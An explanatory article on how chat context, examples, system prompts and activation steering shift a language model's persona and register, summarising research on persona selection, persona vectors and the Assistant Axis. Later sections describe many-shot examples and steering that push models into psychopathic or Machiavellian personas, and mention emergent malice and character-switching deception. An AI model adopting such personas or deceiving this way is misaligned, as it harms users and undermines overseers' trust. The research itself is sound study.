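# How context changes a language model's persona and style: contradictory examples, changes of frame, and requests to drop earlier rules

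## Persona, register and instructions in a chat with a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests as an assistant; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. By default, its replies are helpful, even-tempered and fairly formal. A few sample answers in slang, a story with a part for the model to play, or one sentence cancelling an earlier rule can change the wording of the next reply, and sometimes also the character who seems to be speaking. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during a conversation, so the change in its replies must come from the text of the conversation.

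### A chat is one text

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, describes how a conversation is converted into this sequence. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The common roles are "system" for directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. A template joins the list into one string and adds control tokens, which are special markers that show where each message begins or ends. For many models, the string ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes what is likely to follow. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

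The system prompt is the set of instructions that developers place before the user's first message. In one of the guide's examples, the developer uses it to request the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply opens with "Matey" and explains that helicopters are not food.

A model's context is everything it reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. For example, in the format that OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models, if a user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2, the input for the second answer contains the first question, the first answer and the new question. The reasoning that the model wrote before its first answer normally drops out, unless the model is in the middle of using a tool, but the answer itself stays, along with its tone. The format also has five roles, ranked for cases of conflict.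 This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy and is covered in a later section.

An assistant turn is only text between markers, so an application can put words in it that the model never produced. Hugging Face's guide describes a mild form of this called prefilling, in which the developer writes the first characters of a reply and the model completes it. A developer can also fill whole assistant turns with sample answers, which then appear where the model's own past replies would be. Someone using an ordinary chat window can only paste such samples into a user message.

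### Prediction first, the assistant second

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model. Three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that to continue a story or a forum argument well, the model has to represent the people in it, including their aims, tempers and ways of writing.

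A base model has no character of its own. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. Given only the question, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since such lists are common in its training data. If the question is labelled as a user's line and followed by "Assistant" and a colon, the most likely continuation is an answer. Before models were trained specifically as assistants, researchers also used longer prompts to get this behavior. Marks and colleagues describe one from 2021 that consisted of fourteen conversations in which the assistant was helpful; the base model then behaved the same way in the fifteenth.

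Post-training builds the same behaviour into the weights. The developer uses dialogues to adjust the model so that helpful, accurate replies in the assistant's turn become more probable and harmful or mistaken ones less so. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the many characters the base model can already produce, a view the next section examines.

Even after post-training, the model still produces each reply by continuing a text. According to Understanding AI, this matters in long conversations because a reply that departs from the assistant's character, for instance by flattering a user's false belief, becomes part of the context and makes another such reply more likely. This mechanism is plausible, but the article adds that nobody can be sure it explains particular cases of chatbots going astray.

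### Persona, register, frame, example

A persona is the character whose replies the model produces, with its traits, preferences and manner of speaking. A trained chat model plays the default Assistant persona when nothing in the context asks for another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to individuate such characters, uses a stricter definition. It reserves the word for stable profiles that can be recognised again and have broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, so a single paragraph of slang would not count as a new persona.

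A change in a model's style may well be a new register. A register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, casual or theatrical, and one character can use several, as a doctor does when writing to a colleague and talking to a child. The research literature uses the term more loosely. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long programming sessions, scores replies for "assistant register" and counts among its signs whether the model disclaims having personal preferences, which is more than a matter of tone.

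A frame is the kind of exchange the context implies, such as a work task, a story or a confession. Ding and colleagues change the frame before each test question by inserting a sentence that asks the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. This makes the question a brief aside from the work session without hinting at the answer.

An in-context example is a sample question and answer in the context that shows the model how to reply. The fourteen conversations of 2021 were in-context examples. The base model improved through in-context learning, in which the context changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

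### Style, preferences, identity and values

When people remark that a chatbot "became someone else", they may mean any of four things.

- Style is how a reply sounds. The pirate in Hugging Face's guide gives the right answer about helicopters in odd language.
- Expressed preferences are what the model states that it likes. Asked for its favourite programming language, a model in a fresh chat replies "I don't have preferences"; after a long coding session, Ding and colleagues found, it may simply name Python.
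- Stated identity is who the model claims to be. An agent set up as "Paul" answers, on being asked, that it is Claude.
- Values show in what the model treats as acceptable or worth doing. Under a prompt for an "evil" persona, a harmful task can rank above a harmless one.

The third example is *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), a study of a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In one experiment, the system prompt lacked the persona description, but the earlier conversation remained in the context. All ten agents chatted with the user without any visible break, and all ten called themselves Claude when asked who they were. The study has one author and covers one model, but it is enough to show that an ordinary-looking conversation does not reveal which identity is active.

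A model can also take on a role without changing what it says it is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told models to act as an economist, a lawyer or a debugger. The models typically took on the job but still described themselves as language models.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied personas' values by having models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and computing from the choices how much each persona favoured each task. The evil persona's scores correlated at −0.146 with the default Assistant's, so knowing what the Assistant favours is almost no help in guessing what the evil persona will pick. Choices are better evidence here than what a persona says about its values. *MicroVerse* (2026), which tracks how simulated agents rewrite their own profiles, cautions that self-description,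 behaviour and underlying preferences may differ.

The four are not independent in practice. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) crossed six personality instructions with three roles and three styles, and used GPT-5.2 to generate 1,080 dialogues in each of two languages. A second model rated the speaker's personality. Instructing the model to express itself emotionally or rationally substantially changed how conscientious and agreeable the speaker seemed. Style and role gave distinct impressions of personality even when the prompt specified no trait. The ratings cannot show whether the style instruction changed anything beyond the wording, or whether the rater merely treated the wording as a sign of personality.

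### A running case

Suppose a user opens a chat by asking for formal answers and gets them for several turns. Later, the user pastes in three curt, slangy question-and-answer pairs, writes "forget the formal rule", and asks a new question. The next reply is curt and slangy too.

Three things influence the model's register here. The pairs are in-context examples of a manner to copy. They also change the frame, since an exchange that looked like office correspondence now looks like banter between friends. Finally, the last line explicitly revokes the rule. The revocation alone doesn't explain a shift to slang, because cancelling a request for formality should return the model to its default register, which is polite and complete. Without the revocation, the examples would contradict a formal rule that still applied.

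To separate the three influences, an experimenter has to vary each one independently. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of the conversation (2 × 2 × 2). The frame is difficult to vary on its own because slangy examples also make it more casual. The experimenter can present the same pairs as material for proofreading, which keeps the examples and removes much of the banter, or have the user turn chatty without pasting any pairs. The model's earlier formal replies must be identical in all eight versions because they are also examples, and they push the model toward formality.

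Fraile Navarro's study illustrates why it is worth the labour to vary conditions separately. Paul, an agent, stopped answering as Paul after a run of automated status checks. The failure needed two conditions. The software had left the persona description out of every turn after the first, and automated checks, rather than a rich conversation with a human, came before the first turn without it. When the description stayed in the system prompt, 46 attempts to reproduce the failure produced none, which ruled out the obvious explanation that the repetitive checks alone had crowded the persona out. When the description was missing but a rich conversation came first, the agent kept its identity in all 20 sessions. When one automated check came first instead, all ten sessions went wrong in some way.

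### Four ways of measuring a shift

The most transparent measure is a constraint that a program can check. Ding and colleagues ask for one command, with no introduction and no formatting, and a short script checks whether the reply complies, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But such rules capture little of a reply's style. A script can look for contractions or count sentences, but it can't test whether a reply is formal, and a reply can pass every check even if its tone has changed thoroughly.

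Counts of linguistic features are a broader measure. The same team records six features of each reply: hedging phrases, expressive phrases, whether the reply commits to a named favourite, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The result depends on which features one counts. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles under different personas. The articles shared few three-word sequences across personas, with an overlap of only 0.04 to 0.17, but their use of function words such as "the" and "of" was nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. A register that all the texts share can also hide the differences between them. In *Back in Style* (2026), every simulated conversation was a customer-service conversation, so all of them scored as highly similar and only the small gaps between scores carried information about the persona.

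A judge model, a second language model with a scoring guide, can rate qualities that nobody knows how to count. Its scores depend on which model is used and on the guide. Ding and colleagues compared judges on their four-point scale and found an agreement of κ = 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the judges ranked replies in a similar order (a correlation of 0.75). In the study by Nagao and colleagues, two judges correlated at 0.90 on neuroticism but 0.50 on agreeableness, and there were no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate. Lu and colleagues did compare their judge with a human and report 91.6% agreement on 200 replies, but they tested it on harmfulness, which is easier to recognise than tone. The guide can also fail, as when Fraile Navarro's categories had no clear place for a reply in which the agent called itself Paul and added that it ran on Opus 4.5.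 The original coding counted 15 of 17 agents with an intact system prompt as Paul, and a revised coding counted all 17. A single score may also combine things that should be scored separately. The "sounds like me" rating in *AI and My Values* (2026) deliberately mixes tone with the position taken, so a reply can score well for its tone while misrepresenting the person's values.

The last kind of measurement uses the model's activations instead of its wording. Activations are the lists of numbers inside the model that represent the text at a given layer and position, and researchers look for a direction among them that corresponds to a trait. Lu and colleagues use the difference between average activations in default replies and in role-play, then measure where a given reply lies along that direction. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models;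 Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Distance from the default also doesn't show which persona the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

Gilg and colleagues trained a reading on the default Assistant's task choices. In Gemma-3-27B, harmful replies scored 4.52 points below harmless ones on this reading, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 points above. The reading seems to track what the active persona favours, so it is informative about preferences but unreliable for detecting harm.

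All four methods depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how one detail in a persona description, such as a taste for risk, shifts a model's choice between two answers. They also estimated how training strengthens or weakens each effect. When they reworded the prompt, new estimates made with that wording predicted the answers better than the original estimates did in all six pairs of models tested. Changing the examples or the country often made the original estimates only slightly less accurate. The models were small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Until someone shows that they are, a shift measured with one phrasing of "be formal" should not be assumed to hold for other phrasings.

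## The default Assistant persona and how the model represents it

"Formal" and "professional" describe the default register only loosely. Corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of texts, can describe it more precisely. In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary across 23 registers, found that many of them vary together, and summarised the pattern in six dimensions. The first runs from involved language, which has short words, frequent "you" and verbs such as "assume" and "believe", to informational language, which puts much of its content in nouns. Researchers have since measured the language of human writers, base models and chat models on the same dimensions.

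### A grammar heavy with nouns

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Six models read the first passage and had to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The team then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o differed most on these features:

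| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she closed the door" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he came late annoyed her" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "habitats and species" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken" | about half |

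The resulting prose is dense and full of nouns, but it has fewer passives than stereotypical bureaucratic writing. GPT-4o's vocabulary is also unusual. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and it used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. Neither word would stand out in a novel, but GPT-4o used them in every genre, including news and academic writing.

For Llama 3, the team could compare base models with post-trained ones. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions diverged from human writing much as GPT-4o did. A simple statistical classifier could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, and the post-trained models' texts typically well over 90% of the time. Model size made little difference. Since both versions of Llama were pretrained on the same text, this suggests that the register comes from post-training.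 It is harder to establish which part of post-training is responsible, because developers don't publish the details. The people who rated replies may have liked this kind of prose, or the training may have included many tasks that call for it, such as summarising.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models. Human authors also change style in the course of a text, so the benchmark measures a model's shift against that natural wandering. For each dimension d, the score is

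b_d = mean(human second part − model's continuation) / SE(human second part − human first part)

where SE is the standard error. Most models moved away from involved language and towards explicit reference, spelling out what a human writer would leave to the situation. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text.

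The comparison isn't quite fair to the post-trained models. A base model continued the passage, but a post-trained one tended to answer questions in it, summarise it or rate it, so the team added an instruction to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words. Some of the gap may come from that instruction. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the one Reinhart and colleagues found, and the tendency to treat any text as a task is part of the default persona.

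### How far the register gives way to its surroundings

Both studies gave the model a long sample to copy, but in an ordinary chat the user may only describe what they want. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, therefore described the situation and left the model to work out the register. They had seven post-trained open models write spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, amateur stories and news reports.

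To compare whole collections of texts, the team used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A formula scores how similar any two texts are in their 67 features, and then

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

If the two collections have the same mix of features, the result is close to zero. Two samples of human texts from one register differed by at most about 0.0025. All seven models' texts differed from human texts by more than that in every register. The difference was by far the largest in spoken conversation, where the models' language was less involved than people's speech. Rewording the prompt for that register changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

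Adding up to three human-written examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, though Llama 3.1 8B moved much closer to human writing in stories and news. In conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three.

So when a user pastes in three slangy question-and-answer pairs, the next reply may sound slangy to a reader while its grammar stays close to the default. But Nieth and colleagues asked for passages of about 400 tokens, and noun-heavy grammar has less room to show in a short chat reply. Their creative-writing prompts also made the model's answer begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is typical of the default Assistant and may have weakened the examples' effect.

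The default register also covers a narrower range than human writing. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), newer post-trained models vary less in grammar and vocabulary than either human journalists or older base models. The newer models differ from the base models in both age and training, so the comparison can't show which of the two reduced the variety. Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of all 67 features and found that models generally varied less than people in four of five registers, but more in conversation.

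Language models change the register even when they revise text the user has written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human drafts of argumentative essays, cutting pronouns by 40 to 60% and increasing adjectives by 57 to 90%. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Many of the pronouns the models removed were the "I" of a writer arguing from experience.

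This pull is strong, but its strength depends on the context. Milička and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short request to continue a text and then with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, which begins "You are ChatGPT". With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt, even though the weights were the same. The prompts differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the name "ChatGPT" caused the change.

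The register can also disappear completely. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the technical data of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in a file. Post-training had made assistant-like text very probable after the marker that opens an assistant turn, but much less so elsewhere.

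### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can play, the Assistant. In this theory, which they call the persona selection model, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves. If this is right, the dense and courteous prose is how the Assistant talks.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is older than its name. In 2022, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus each discussed how language models come to model the agents behind a text. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that role play and simulation are useful ways to understand what chatbots do. Marks and colleagues add a survey of the evidence.

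One can write the core of the idea as a sum over characters:

P(reply | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(reply | character, context)

Post-training makes the Assistant by far the most probable character in an assistant turn, but a new context can shift the probability to another character. In a strict version of the theory, post-training only updates these probabilities, as evidence does in Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, because post-trained models also contain features that their base models lack.

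Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from unintended side effects of training. Researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. The persona selection model's explanation is that a malicious character would plausibly write such code unprompted, so training on the code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. When the user's message explicitly requests insecure code, writing it is just following instructions, and the same training no longer has the broad effect. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states.

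A reader who commented on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code is written by careless programmers, not saboteurs, so if the model had stayed harmless, defenders could have said that it had correctly inferred a well-meaning amateur. One of the authors replied that the training examples look egregious, with vulnerabilities added for no apparent reason. The critic still thought that careless programmers are so common that even bad code is weak evidence of malice. Their disagreement depends on how often such code is in fact malicious, which neither of them measured. The critic conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away. Still, most of the theory's support comes from results that were already known, which is a real weakness, because predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

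There is also evidence from ordinary behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, which apparently leads to worse decisions. A developer would have little reason to train a model to do this. In a shorter statement, *persona selection model*, Anthropic goes further and writes that it would not know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. The even temper of the default register is therefore also only usual behaviour.

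Researchers find much the same internal representations in a model before and after post-training. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, usually works on the post-trained model even if it was trained on the base model. In GPT-4o, one feature that strongly controls the malicious behavior caused by bad training data is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training documents. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret, in which case current methods would overstate how much carries over.

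### Where the theory strains

Some model behaviour doesn't resemble any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor following contradictory stage directions. They suggest that the model represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to suspiciously easy questions. This may be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the behaviour, and a theory that can attribute every odd reply to a poor performance is hard to refute.

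In a sharper test, the researchers wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers, whereas its base model was usually near 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice.

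Marks and colleagues describe several ways to interpret such results. At one extreme, the language model is an alien agent with its own aims that uses the Assistant as a mask. Online discussions picture this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims beyond theirs. On this view, the coin result comes from the Assistant's traits leaking into other text. An intermediate view adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. With such a mechanism, the model could deceive users even though the character speaking isn't lying. For example, a model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could learn to lie, or it could respond to questions about them by switching to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. Marks and colleagues don't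 claim to know which view is correct.

Critics doubt that the theory will hold as training changes. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that developers can fairly easily select for a trait such as helpfulness, but calls persona theory an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour. Another commenter on the post expects that extended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, will gradually distort the Assistant into something unlike any character in the pre-training text. Marks and colleagues report that the theory did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they base this on impression rather than measurement.

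Which of these views is correct matters little for a change of tone, because under all of them the context can influence which character speaks. It matters more for values, because if something other than the character is pursuing aims, replies that stay in character are weaker evidence of what the system will do.

### Persona vectors

If a model represents characters internally, researchers should be able to find them in its activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this for single traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their method begins with a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. The model produces replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the averages:

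v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To measure the trait in a new reply, researchers calculate how far its activation h lies along the vector v, using (h · v) / |v|. A higher value indicates more of the trait. To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to its activations as it writes.

Marks and colleagues describe how steering with these vectors produces the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, in-context examples of a trait, and training also move the activations along the trait's vector. Prompts and training therefore act partly through the same internal representation, so measuring activations along the vector can show that a prompt has changed the persona.

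The readings don't fully predict the model's replies. The "evil" vector breaks down into narrower features, including insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, so two prompts can raise the reading by the same amount and lead to quite different replies. The vector also comes from averages over replies that clearly show or clearly lack the trait, so it should be most reliable for obvious shifts and may not be able to rank two slightly brusque replies.

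### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues extended the method from traits to whole characters. They listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model identified the replies that played the role fully and those that played it in part, and the team averaged the activations for each group. Depending on the model, this produced between 377 and 463 vectors, each representing one character.

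The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. The main direction was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lie towards one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. The remaining directions differed more between models and were harder to name.

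To place the default persona on this map, the researchers collected replies to the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They scaled each direction from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles. The default was only 0.03 from the end of the main direction, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine directions they checked. They had calculated the directions from the roles alone, so the method did not force the default to be near an end.

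The Assistant Axis is the difference between average activations in default replies and in role-play. It points in a similar direction to the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean identical directions).

When the team repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" lay at one end of the main direction, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. The first three are close to what a reader would guess from the default Assistant's prose. Gemma's default is closest to calm and methodical traits, while Llama's is closer to patient and diplomatic ones.

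In 18,777 replies from ordinary chats, the persona directions explained only between 19.4 and 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. Register depends partly on syntax, so a change in a reply's wording may barely change its position along the persona directions.

A similar structure exists before post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read replies written by the post-trained version, its main directions were nearly identical to the post-trained version's. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of character when it reads, but not which of them it would write.

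### Pushing the model along the axis

Steering a model along the axis tests whether the axis affects what the model writes. Lu and colleagues first tried this on two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using axes taken from the post-trained versions. The models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant end, they wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, described themselves more often as friendly or kind, and wrote less often about a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to build on helpful human types already present in the base model, with post-training adding the information that it is an AI.

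The team steered the post-trained models in the opposite direction, away from the Assistant. They used 50 roles near the Assistant end, including the economist and the debugger that still called themselves language models, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" After steering, the models often stopped calling themselves language models. Qwen said as an economist that it had been born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen was the most likely of the models to claim a human life, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama took on both about equally.

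Stronger steering also changed how the models spoke. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, and Qwen, in the role of a debugger, said that it prayed to "the god of the code". Style and stated identity can change separately, but this intervention changed both. A prompt may not have the same effect, because steering alters the activations directly and at a strength the experimenter chooses.

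Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training places the model in the Assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there. "Loosely" is their judgement, since there is no standard for how firmly a model should be tethered. They also found that models moved away from the default in some long conversations without any steering, and that capping the activations limited this movement. Later sections cover both results. The three models have between 27 and 70 billion parameters and did not reason at length before replying, so a current flagship model might be harder to move. A single straight line may also be too simple a description of the Assistant, and part of the persona may be in the weights without ever appearing in the activations.

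Lu and colleagues' finding that models are only loosely tied to the Assistant persona seems at odds with the corpus studies, where models kept their register even when given a long sample or asked for minimal edits. But the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues scored who the model claimed to be, and the corpus studies counted grammatical features such as clauses and nouns. Post-training may fix grammar more firmly than identity. If so, a model that introduces itself as Alex Carter could still use nominalisations at twice the human rate.

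## How examples that contradict the default add up

In the persona selection model, each character contributes to a reply in proportion to its probability given the context, but the theory doesn't specify how fast those probabilities change. One slangy answer in the context is weak evidence that someone other than the default Assistant persona is speaking, and fifty are strong evidence. At some number in between, another persona replaces the default. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for when this happens and test it on several chat models.

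### From Bayes' rule to log odds

The formula allows only two possibilities. One is the target persona c, which the examples display. The other is everything else, c′, which in practice mostly means the default Assistant. If x is the context, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the target persona after the model has read it:

P(c | x) = P(c) × P(x | c) / [P(c) × P(x | c) + P(c′) × P(x | c′)]

P(c) is the prior, the probability of persona c before any examples. P(x | c) is the likelihood, the probability of the examples x if that persona were speaking.

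Dividing P(c | x) by P(c′ | x) removes the long denominator and leaves the odds:

P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds after the examples equal the log odds before them plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Log odds of 0 mean that both possibilities are equally probable, and negative log odds mean that the default is more probable. The first term, b, is the starting tendency. For an unpleasant persona, b is usually well below zero because post-training has made such characters improbable in an assistant turn.

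The second term comes from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume, following research on how people learn concepts, that a persona's log-likelihood falls in proportion to the number of example answers that don't fit it. In their main experiment, every answer fits the target persona, so only the default's log-likelihood falls, by the same amount with each example. On this assumption alone, ten examples would lower it ten times as much as one.

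Language models discount later examples, however. Earlier studies had found that the gain from each further example shrinks according to a power law. If the n-th example contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, then N examples contribute approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

Writing γ for A / (1 − α) gives the formula:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here γ is the weight of the examples and α is the discount on later ones. At α = 0 every example counts equally, and as α approaches 1 the later ones add very little. To turn log odds into a probability, one uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

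probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

(One equation in the paper has additional minus signs. With the usual definition of the sigmoid, they would make the persona less probable as examples accumulate, which is the opposite of what the experiments show.)

Steering adds one more term. If the model represents the persona along a straight direction in its activations, adding m times that direction shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the text. It therefore works like a change in the prior:

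log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

The crossover N* is the number of examples at which the log odds reach zero:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b + a·m is already positive, the target persona is ahead before the first example.

### An invented case

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log odds are then −4 + √N.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
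| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 |

The first example adds 1 to the log odds, the second 0.41 and the sixteenth only 0.13.

With b = −2, the crossover falls from 16 examples to 4. Halving the starting tendency quarters the number of examples because the exponent 1/(1−α) is 2 here. Steering towards the persona with a·m = 2 would also lower the crossover to 4, while steering away from it with a·m = −1 would raise it to 25. If a casual opening or a line in the system prompt also shifts b, even a small shift could replace many examples.

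The evidence in this invented case builds up smoothly, but a user would probably report a sudden switch. One reason is that the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. A rise in log odds from −4 to −3 lifts the probability by 3 percentage points, but a rise from 0 to 1 lifts it by 23, so early examples add evidence but barely change the probability. Another reason is that researchers often plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. Going from one example to two adds 2 points, going from 8 to 16 adds 26, and going from 16 to 32 adds 34. No single example adds much more than 3 points, so some of the suddenness comes from the logarithmic axis.

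A user also sees only the model's replies and can't see the probabilities behind them. A model that always gives its most probable answer would keep to the default through 15 examples and abandon it from the 17th on. A model that samples its answers at random would already answer in the persona about one time in eight after four examples, and the user may dismiss those replies as flukes.

The switch can be sharper or more gradual at the same crossover point. With b = −8 and γ = 2, the crossover is still 16, but the probability climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 between 9 and 25 examples instead of between 4 and 36. A strong default with very clear examples against it should therefore give way more abruptly than a weak default with vague ones.

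### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of questions from an existing collection of persona tests. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the "dark triad". The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, so a model can't imitate the persona by always giving the same answer.

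The team put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the context as earlier turns of the chat, then asked a new question and measured the probability of the persona's answer. They repeated this at many steering strengths, averaging over 100 random sequences for each number of examples. They then fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona.

For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average across the five personas, and predicted and actual crossovers at 0.97. The figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The team fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at held-out strengths, with the full range of example counts available throughout. The correlations therefore don't show that a model's behaviour after 10 examples predicts its behaviour after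 100.

High correlations are also weaker evidence here than elsewhere, because the probabilities rise from near 0 to near 1 along an S, and many S-shaped curves would fit them closely. The fit to both interventions at once, using the same four numbers, is stronger evidence. Steering shifted the learning curve towards fewer or more examples, roughly as an extra term in the log odds should.

The researchers picked personas they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the main experiment can't measure how often examples fail. Even so, some personas took more examples than others. Narcissism had a later crossover than the others and responded less to mild steering, perhaps because its examples are less distinctive.

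The main experiment used small models and two-way choices, but further tests covered a larger model and a three-way choice. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well (a correlation of 0.98), and the model began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the small models often needed more. In this comparison, at least, the larger model moved away from its default sooner. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that already suit the Assistant, such as an interest in science. In the three-way task, the examples swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" among financial sentences. The formula again fitted well (0.96), though the model needed many more examples than for the personas.

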